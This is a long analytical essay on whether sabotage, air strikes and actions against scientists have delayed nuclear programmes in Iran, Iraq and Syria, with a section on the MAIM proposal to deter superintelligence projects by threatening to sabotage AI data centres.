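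In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) finds the evidence that Stuxnet did damage circumstantial. She argues that it may have been a net benefit to Iran because it exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix, while other governments believed that the programme had suffered a major setback, "leaving Iran to progress quietly" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*).

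They disagree mainly about what to compare Iran's output with. Barzashka compares it with earlier output and finds growth, while Albright and colleagues compare it with what the plant might have produced without Stuxnet and find a shortfall. The second comparison is the right one for measuring delay, but it requires guessing how well a plant full of unreliable centrifuges would otherwise have run. Barzashka accepts that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet. Her claim of a net benefit to Iran is harder to accept, because it assumes that other governments relaxed, whereas they sharply tightened sanctions on Iran in 2010 and 2012.

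The evidence seems to support, at most, a claim that Stuxnet delayed the expansion of the Natanz plant by some months. By 2013 Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium was almost ten times its 2008 level. Stuxnet may still have been worthwhile for Washington if it helped persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz, but centrifuge counts can't show whether it did.

Stuxnet also had drawbacks. It spread to computers far beyond Iran, where anyone could study and copy it. Iran put more effort into computer attacks of its own, and in 2012 malicious software that American officials traced to Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, thinks that such operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Stuxnet did physical damage, but it took years to prepare and its makers couldn't contain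 it. Jason Healey, another specialist, replies that repeated attacks may together have a greater effect than any single one, and that governments have so far been cautious about how much damage they try to do.

### Explosions at Natanz

The later attacks on Natanz were cruder. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building where Iran assembled new centrifuges. Iran blamed sabotage, and Israel was the main suspect. Iran lost equipment for making its more advanced centrifuges, but soon announced that it would replace the building with one inside a nearby mountain.

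On 11 April 2021 the underground enrichment plant lost power. David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that the aim was probably to destroy centrifuges, although the first reports had treated the electricity supply as the target. Engineers can restore power quickly, but a centrifuge has to slow down gently, and if the main and backup supplies fail together, vibration can tear it apart.

Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from 20%, and it began within the week. It also promised to replace the broken machines with better ones. Iranian officials presented this as their answer to the attack, though they may have wanted to enrich further anyway to gain leverage in negotiations with the United States and other countries over the 2015 agreement. The attack gave them a public justification for taking almost all of the remaining steps to weapons-grade uranium, so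 it may have brought a bomb closer even if it destroyed many centrifuges.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using sabotage as a threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work.

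Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. Every other country would be in danger if the builder lost control of the superintelligence, and its rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to start. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

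They expect a rival to begin with spying and covert sabotage, and give Stuxnet as an example of such sabotage. The rival could then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and would bomb the data centre only as a last resort.

If the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out, and both sides slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats that as an advantage over a race, in which each side tries to slow the other while speeding itself up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up in such a standoff by default, but that the standoff will be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

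Seeing what the other side is doing may be the hardest part. Inspectors could count the cascades at Natanz, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new model. A sudden advance may also come from a better method instead of more chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage, including informers inside the AI companies, and want governments to state which projects they would regard as a threat. Spies could probably learn a good deal, because large AI companies employ thousands of people. But American intelligence was wrong about the first Soviet bomb and about many nuclear programmes that didn't exist, and under MAIM a false alarm could lead to an attack.

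Sabotage also risks escalation. AI companies have good reason to protect themselves against hackers, and better AI may help them do it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either might wrongly doubt that the other would bomb a data centre. The proposal responds that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. It recommends that the two sides agree in advance how they expect a confrontation to escalate, and that companies build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. However, remote sites might also make it easier for a leader to order an attack.

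A company can also spread its computing over many sites, so that an attacker would have to disable several at about the same time. The Norwegian saboteurs had only one plant to attack and, later, one ferry. Companies already do some training across distant data centres, although for a large model this is slower and more awkward than using one big site. Defenders of MAIM can reply that the most advanced projects still need more chips than anyone can easily hide, and that damaging part of a network may be enough to spoil a training run. But the company can store copies of its model elsewhere and resume from the last one. A rival would have to keep finding new ways in to hold the project back for years.

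MAIM also relies on both covert sabotage and credible threats, which are hard to combine. Covert sabotage works best when the victim doesn't recognise it, as at Natanz, where the operators blamed themselves, but a threat works only if the other side believes it. The most convincing proof would be to demonstrate existing access to the other side's systems, but the company would then lock the attacker out. A government can avoid this problem by threatening to destroy buildings, which can't be hidden from a missile, but that threat is the most likely to start a war.

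## Air strikes on weapons facilities

Air strikes can do far more damage than sabotage, but the attacker can seldom deny them and may start a war. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. Governments have also considered attacks and dropped the idea. President Kennedy thought seriously about striking China's nuclear plants before its first test in 1964. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute.

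Air strikes can destroy reactors, centrifuges, and the buildings and power supplies they need, but not what engineers have learned. They also tend to miss material the government has moved and plants the attacker doesn't know about. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but parts of the programme survived because American intelligence had not found them. UN inspectors dismantled those parts after the war.

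A strike causes a net delay only if it destroys something the programme still needs. If a country has already hidden enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, wrecking its enrichment plant limits how many bombs it can build but doesn't delay the first.

### The raid on Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor whose core sat in a pool of ordinary water, a poor design for making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

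Israel had reason to believe him, since Iraq had fought against it in 1948 and 1973. Israeli diplomats failed to talk France out of the sale, and neither the explosion at La Seyne-sur-Mer nor the killing of scientists who worked for Iraq stopped the project. Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to bomb the reactor before it started running, because a later attack could spread radioactive material. Israel also knew from its own deception at Dimona how a government could mislead outsiders about a reactor.

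Begin's colleagues disagreed about the danger, as Bennett Ramberg describes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. When the security cabinet met on 14 October 1980, the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb or whether a raid would work. They also expected serious political damage. Begin told them that there would be no other Holocaust in that century, and nobody opposed him openly.

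On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The F-16s were operating very close to their maximum range, according to *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action*, so they could not have fought their way past enemy aircraft.

Begin said afterwards that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs". How long that would have taken depends on how much plutonium Osirak could make, and the estimates differ widely. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, collected them. The last column of the table divides the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms by each estimate:

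| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

The CIA thought that Iraq could make 10 kilograms of plutonium a year by surrounding the core of the Osirak reactor with a blanket of uranium, but that the French or the IAEA would notice. Even by Israel's estimate, Iraq would have needed about five years to make the five bombs Begin spoke of.

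All these figures assume that Iraq could have made plutonium despite the French technicians, who were due to stay until 1989, and the IAEA inspectors. Reiter thinks this would have been nearly impossible to hide. Making enough for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the pool. It would also have used more fuel than research needed, and France, the only supplier, could have stopped deliveries.

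Critics of the inspections had one good precedent in Iraq's refusal to admit IAEA inspectors for a few months after Iranian aircraft attacked the site in September 1980. Iraq said the building was unsafe, but some French technicians stayed, and the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq could also have expelled everyone and seized the fuel for a bomb, but France had delivered only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than half a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed to make a bomb.

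### Iraq's answer

Saddam had imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, before the raid. In September 1981 Saddam brought Jafar back and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* cites a figure of 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years, given by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who defected. Other Iraqis have accused Hamza of lying about the programme, so Reiter's lower figure is safer.

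The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar and other scientists after the American invasion of 2003. They said that before the raid the nuclear programme had lacked clear direction from the government and the facilities it needed. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, although it also forced the country onto a slower and more difficult technical route. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a shorter version of her argument from International Security, adds that Iraq never meant Osirak to produce plutonium for bombs, but to teach Iraqi scientists skills they could use later at a reactor without inspectors.

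Iraq stayed in the NPT after the raid. Jafar argued that leaving would reveal its intentions, and inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while he worked elsewhere. His scientists tried several ways of enriching uranium, chiefly centrifuges and a method that uses magnets to separate beams of uranium atoms by weight. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar estimated that they would be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright estimated that it would have had enough for two by 1995. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the war and inspections that followed ended the programme.

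Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium into enrichment, which its scientists could not master in time. Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s and later headed Israeli military intelligence, argues in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* that the raid delayed Iraq for longer than the physical damage alone would have done. One reason is that a strike can make a programme so notorious that its suppliers leave. France declined to rebuild the reactor, even though Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay.

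Reiter replies that France was already moving towards a less dangerous reactor fuel before the raid, and that Osirak would not have given Iraq a bomb anyway. By 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core, or the device that starts the chain reaction. A plutonium bomb would have needed both too, so having plutonium earlier would not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991.

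The raid's effect on Iraq's weapons program depends largely on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Captured Iraqi records show that he repeatedly told his aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, so the raid didn't create that desire. But he had also locked up two of his best physicists, which suggests he wasn't in a hurry. The growth in the program's staff and money can't all be due to the raid either, because the war with Iran, which lasted until 1988, gave Saddam another reason to want the bomb.

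The published evidence suggests that Israel's 1981 raid closed off a slow route to a weapon that foreigners were watching, and pushed Iraq to start sooner on a hidden one. The raid probably gained little time and may have lost some. Even so, the secret programme never produced a weapon, and Israel could not have known at the time how badly Iraq's scientists were organised.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would do the United States too much political harm.

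Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to limit what inspectors could learn from them, and did not rebuild the reactor. Few foreign leaders criticised Israel, though almost all had condemned its 1981 raid.

Iraq and Syria each lost their reactor and their foreign supplier, but Iraq had far more resources to continue. It had oil money and scientists who could start on enrichment, and in the 1980s it bought centrifuge technology from West Germany. Ramberg concludes that a strike can end a programme if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Syria also had little time to recover, as civil war broke out less than four years after the raid and would probably have stopped a second attempt.

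Braut-Hegghammer proposes a more general rule. A country that has barely started may give up after an attack because rebuilding looks too expensive. One that has already mastered enrichment can rebuild quickly and may decide it needs a bomb to prevent the next attack. Countries in between could respond either way. Syria fits this rule well. Iraq fits less well, because by her account its programme was immature and lacked direction in 1981, yet it expanded after the attack. She offers the rule only as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it.

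### Studies of many strikes

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps gathered a larger set of cases by including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. The first of their studies, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers 1941 to 2000. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation holds attackers back. States attack when they think the other government might use a bomb or behave more aggressively once it has one.

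Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) argue in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that that fear is usually greater when the two countries have fought before and the target is a dictatorship. The raids on Iraq and Syria were the only peacetime strikes in their data, and Israel had fought several wars against both countries. When they wrote, Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, so they considered an attack on Iran less likely than newspapers suggested.

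The forecast was wrong, since Israel attacked Iran in 2025, but the two countries had already fought by then, which is consistent with the theory behind the forecast. Iran fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and Israel struck back both times. According to the Washington Institute, Israeli aircraft destroyed radars that guided Iranian air defences, including one that protected the nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan.

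*Attacking the Atom* (2011) found that some air strikes slowed the target's nuclear programme. In those cases, the attacker knew where the important buildings were, and the target had concentrated its work in one place and depended on foreign suppliers. Iran met none of these conditions. It had spread its work over many sites, could make its own centrifuges, and had hidden one enrichment plant, which it admitted to in 2009.

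The peacetime record before 2025 makes bombing look more effective than it would be against a large, dispersed programme, because that record comes from easy targets. Israel bombed Iraq and Syria partly because a single raid on one building could succeed. The United States decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, partly because of the expected military consequences.

David Allison and Tyler Bowen are more pessimistic in "Counterproductive Counterproliferation?", their chapter in the collection by Herzog and colleagues. According to Herzog's summary for the Belfer Center, they argue that attacks are unlikely to stop a government that wants nuclear weapons to protect itself from being overthrown, because an attack confirms its fear. Saddam reacted in much this way. The Syrian government presumably felt no safer after the 2007 strike, but it couldn't act on its fear.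 So the argument is more worrying in the case of a country with Iran's skills than one with Syria's.

### The attacks on Iran in June 2025

By mid-2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, nearly enough for ten bombs if enriched further. It could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days. Building a crude device would have taken months more, and building a missile warhead would have taken a year or longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

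Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined in on 21 June. The main nuclear targets were:

- Natanz, where Israel destroyed a small enrichment plant above ground and the building that supplied the site's power. American bombs later hit the underground plant, which held 102 of Iran's 126 cascades.
- Fordow, a plant too deep underground for Israel's bombs. The United States dropped 12 bombs on it, each weighing 30,000 pounds (about 13.6 tonnes). Fordow had only 16 cascades but had recently produced about 90% of Iran's 60% uranium.
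- Isfahan, where Israel bombed the buildings for turning uranium into gas for centrifuges or into metal. American cruise missiles struck the entrances to tunnels in which Iran stored enriched uranium.
- Arak, where Israel hit an unfinished reactor that was still years from operating.

Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. President Trump and his critics then argued over how much time the attacks had bought. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reports most of the estimates:

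| Who | When (2025) | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | 23 June | A few months | The nuclear programme |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | "Many years" | Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Late June | "Years" | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
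| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June | Months | Starting to enrich uranium again |
| President Trump | Repeatedly, including 29 June | "Obliterated" | The nuclear programme |
| Pentagon | 2 July | One to two years | The nuclear programme |

Gabbard and Grossi could both be right, because Iran might need years to rebuild three large plants but only months to get some centrifuges spinning in a small one. Other estimates do conflict. The Defense Intelligence Agency found that the centrifuges were largely intact, according to a news story on the leaked report by Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025). But Grossi thought that the vibration had probably destroyed the ones at Fordow, even if no bomb had reached the hall. The White House called the agency's report "flat-out wrong".

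None of the people making these estimates had seen inside the plants. The American and Israeli governments also had a clear interest in reporting a long delay, since they had ordered the attacks. The leaked report went against that interest, which makes it more credible, but it was written within two days of the bombing.

### The missing step to a bomb

The number of centrifuges destroyed is a poor guide to how soon Iran could make one bomb, because Iran had already done nearly all the enrichment. If Iran kept about 44 kilograms of its 60% uranium, roughly a tenth of the stock, turning this into 25 kilograms of 90% uranium would take about 56 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. This figure comes from the standard formula and assumes the waste is still at 20%. The IR-6, one of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, can perhaps do five units a year, so a single cascade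 of 170 would finish in about three and a half weeks. Fordow alone had seven cascades of IR-6s enriching uranium before the attack.

Iran may well have had that many spare centrifuges. Inspectors had not been inside its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and Iran had been making the machines faster than it installed them. The day before Israel attacked, Iran announced that it had built a third enrichment plant, which Grossi said was at Isfahan. On 13 June it told the IAEA that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. Trucks appeared at Fordow on 19 June. Some may only have carried the earth that Iran used to seal the tunnels, but they could also have taken uranium away.

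American officials answered that the uranium no longer mattered. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Iran could not make a weapon after losing the plant at Isfahan that would turn uranium gas into metal. Losing the plant would slow Iran down, but probably not for long. Iran had already made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory, and the IAEA estimates that conversion takes one to three weeks once a workshop is ready. Losing equipment and experienced scientists could slow the later steps more.

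The delay to a first bomb could be a few months or several years, depending mainly on whether Iran could get at its uranium and had working centrifuges at an unmonitored site. Iran would also have to choose between speed and secrecy, and a careful government might go slowly because Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme so thoroughly. The attacks probably delayed a large arsenal by longer, because each further bomb needs more enriched uranium and Iran had lost most of its known capacity to make it.

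These estimates measure Iran's ability to build a bomb, but not whether it had decided to build one. If American intelligence was right that Iran's leader had given no such order, the attacks did not interrupt a rush to build a bomb. Their long-term effect then depends more on whether they made him or his successors want one, which damage reports don't measure.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and both governments named the nuclear programme as one of their main reasons. A ceasefire was in place by late April.

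The IAEA's reports of 4 June 2026 give the most reliable account of which declared nuclear sites the attackers hit this time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) names three that the agency listed:

- a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuges, which Israel had already bombed in 2025;
- the plant that produced heavy water;
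- the plant at Ardakan that turned uranium ore into yellowcake, the concentrate from which the later steps begin.

None of the three sites enriched uranium. Losing them would make it harder to replace centrifuges, start a heavy-water reactor or bring new uranium into the programme. That could delay a large arsenal, but it would do little to delay a bomb made from the existing stock. The agency's list leaves out sites linked to weapons research, which the United States and Israel struck in both years, and it doesn't describe how badly any site was damaged.

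The IAEA's overall assessment hardly changed from the one it issued the day before the war, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). This doesn't prove that the second campaign achieved nothing, because inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025 and so could not measure any change. They still could not account for Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. They named the Isfahan tunnels as a place where Iran had stored some of it, and were concerned about activity there in early February.

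In June 2026 Trump was still insisting that Iran give up the uranium, while negotiators worked on a preliminary deal that would leave the nuclear questions for later.

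## Scientists, know-how and defection

Bombs destroyed much of Iran's nuclear equipment, but many of the people who had designed and run it survived and could train others. As Agahi (2026) points out in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, nobody can dismantle knowledge like a centrifuge. Governments have therefore recruited, detained, frightened or killed a rival's scientists, or paid them to stay in their own country. These measures slow a programme only if the scientists are hard to replace.

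### Skills that documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which, like the ability to ride a bicycle, can't be learned from written instructions alone. They think that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the drawings would survive but the skill would die out, and a government that wanted a bomb would largely have to reinvent it.

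Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American bombs. Its founders expected the work to be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium, and the first plan was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of them worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

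MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer simulations of up to a million lines of code, but the interviewees said that these still left out important physics and that only an experienced person could tell when to trust them. Designers considered a prediction within 25% of a bomb's measured power pretty good. One had tried to write a secret textbook and given up. A trained physicist needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the whole job. The interviewees estimated that the United States had only 50 to 70 experienced designers.

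Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to say that their skill depended on testing. But MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, notes that colleagues who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement either. A more serious problem is that nearly all the designers had worked on small, light, efficient weapons, where slight errors matter, whereas a first bomb can be large and crude. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from public sources, an experiment described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a credible design but never had to build it, and Los Alamos had run into most of its trouble during building.

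Tacit knowledge also becomes less important as manufacturers build it into machines. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor. Companies now sell accelerators ready-made, as Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. Iraq tried to benefit from this in the 1980s by buying furnaces, presses, fast cameras and computer programs from Western companies. But it still had no finished bomb design in 1991, largely because it lacked skilled people. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

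Work with living organisms seems to depend even more on practice. The Soviet germ-weapons programme opened a plant in Kazakhstan to produce a weapon that other Soviet institutes had already developed. Written procedures weren't enough, so experienced staff had to move there, and the work still took years. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and some trained scientists but nobody with that kind of experience, and all its attempted germ attacks in the early 1990s failed.

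### Copying the American bomb

British scientists helped to build the American bomb, more than twenty of them at Los Alamos. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended the cooperation. The British had to leave their papers behind, so they wrote a manual from memory and set out to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The British scientists who had worked on the American bomb during the war could list its parts and explain the principle, but they had not worked on every part, and knowing what the finished bomb looked like didn't tell them how to make it. In 1944 Britain had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 its atomic programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The designers also decided that it was unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb, so they had to depart from the proven design. They were still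 solving serious problems in the last months before the successful test in October 1952.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare several programmes, taking the start as the point when a government began serious development:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Staff from an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
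| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Every later programme took at least as long as the first, which suggests that each had to relearn a good deal. But these periods include the time needed to make plutonium or enriched uranium, so they are weak evidence about weapon design alone. Britain also took longer than the Soviet Union, even though it had people from Los Alamos and the Soviet Union had only stolen papers. Stalin gave his project priority over nearly everything else, while those running the British project had to argue with other departments for skilled staff. Money and priority probably mattered at least as much as tacit knowledge.

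The American law made it slower and harder for Britain to build the bomb, but Britain still built one. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States began sharing designs with it again.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union and in June 1945 gave a courier a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. He was one of several sources. *Notes on Dark Sun*, notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov mentions about 3,000 pages of new espionage material. A Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found some 10,000 pages in its safes.

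Soviet designers were already working on their own bomb but decided it was safer to copy the American one. Yuli Khariton, who led them, later said that Fuchs's material hardly reduced the work because they still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number.

In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, and historians usually say one or two years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in September 1951, which fits an upper limit of about two years. The stolen bomb diagram may have saved less time than that, because the plutonium for the first bomb wasn't ready until the summer of 1949, and designers who finished earlier would have had to wait for it. Knowing that the Americans had succeeded with plutonium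 probably helped more, because the Soviet Union could concentrate on that route first instead of putting equal effort into several.

### Recruiting and detaining scientists

From late 1943 an American mission code-named Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close. The mission continued, partly to keep German scientists away from the Soviet Union and France. In 1945 Britain held ten of the scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, for six months in a country house and secretly recorded their conversations.

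Detaining these ten scientists did little to slow the Soviet Union, which found other specialists. Nikolaus Riehl, who knew how to make pure uranium metal in bulk, helped set up production near Moscow. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked on centrifuges for years. After the Soviet Union let him leave in 1956, he rebuilt the machine in the United States, largely from memory. His work led to the Urenco centrifuges whose designs A. Q. Khan stole.

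Both sides also wanted rocket engineers. The United States brought over about 1,600 German specialists of all kinds, including Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 specialists east, most of them in a single night. Germany had enough experts to supply both countries, so neither could do much to slow the other by taking them.

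### Paying weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons laboratories employed tens of thousands of people. Inflation soon wiped out most of the value of their wages, which often came months late. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire the scientists. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began making grants in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research, and the centre paid them directly so that their institutes couldn't keep the money.

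Over about two decades the centre spent more than $800 million on projects involving some 70,000 people. That is less than $12,000 a person for the whole period, including equipment, which is very little compared with the cost of an air strike or even of a large export control agency.

In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. Ball and Gerber adjusted for other differences between the two groups, but scientists who win foreign grants may also have better prospects at home, which could explain part of the result.

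The feared exodus of Soviet weapons scientists doesn't seem to have happened. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where aspiring nuclear states found their workforce if they weren't recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons designers. Dennis names a possible exception, Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist who apparently taught Iranians about fast-acting detonators. Danilenko has said he worked only on making tiny diamonds with explosives. Russia also restricted travel by people who knew secrets, so the grants can't be the only reason they stayed.

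Some of the money went to people it was not meant for. In 2007 auditors working for the US Congress reviewed 97 projects in a related American programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid had never claimed any experience with weapons. The Moscow centre's grants usually paid for part-time work, so a scientist could take one and keep designing weapons for Russia. Russian wages had recovered by the 2000s, and Russia left the centre in 2015.

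### Expelling and frightening scientists

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and questioned von Braun for the US Army in 1945. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a communist, and the army withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to go home to China, officials detained him and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 the United States deported him as China released captured American airmen.

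Qian took charge of China's missile research, and in October 1966 a Chinese missile carried a live nuclear warhead to its target. Dan Kimball, a former US navy secretary who had opposed expelling Qian, called the expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China had no missile programme until 1956, so keeping Qian in California probably did little to delay one. His part is easy to exaggerate, since the Soviet Union gave China missiles to copy and sent engineers to help, but he knew how to organise a large research programme and trained many of the people who ran China's.

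Israel did better by frightening German engineers out of Egypt, where they were building rockets. According to Tobey (2020), Mossad killed Heinz Krug, whose company bought parts for the project, in 1962 and later tried to kill an electronics expert. Letter bombs killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two men working for Israel after they threatened the daughter of one of the engineers, and the embarrassment helped force out the head of Mossad.

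West Germany then offered the engineers good jobs at home, and by the middle of the decade most had left Egypt. The rockets never got a reliable guidance system. The threats made the jobs more attractive, so it is hard to say which did more to make the engineers leave. Unlike most scientists in a national weapons programme, the Germans were foreigners working for pay and had somewhere safe to go.

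### Killing scientists

In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg had a pistol and orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close. Heisenberg gave no such sign. Germany had abandoned the bomb two years earlier, so killing him would not have delayed it. Several Manhattan Project scientists who had studied with Heisenberg still overestimated his part in the German programme.

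Gizmodo's *Targeting Nuclear Scientists Used to Be Covert Ops* reports that two political scientists have collected nearly 100 cases of governments targeting nuclear scientists between 1944 and 2025. In June 1980, Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian physicist working for Iraq, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel room. Iraq continued work on the Osirak reactor, and Israel bombed it a year later.

In 2010 and 2011 attackers in Iran killed three men linked to its nuclear programme and wounded a fourth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who later ran the national atomic energy organisation. Attackers killed another man linked to the programme in January 2012. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many regarded as the programme's architect, was shot dead in November 2020. Most accounts attribute these attacks to Israel. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more scientists, including Abbasi.

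The 2026 attacks also hit less senior people. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) describes the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young scientist about whom little is known beyond a few papers and his doctoral studies. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets ranged from laboratory workers to the factories that supplied the laboratories.

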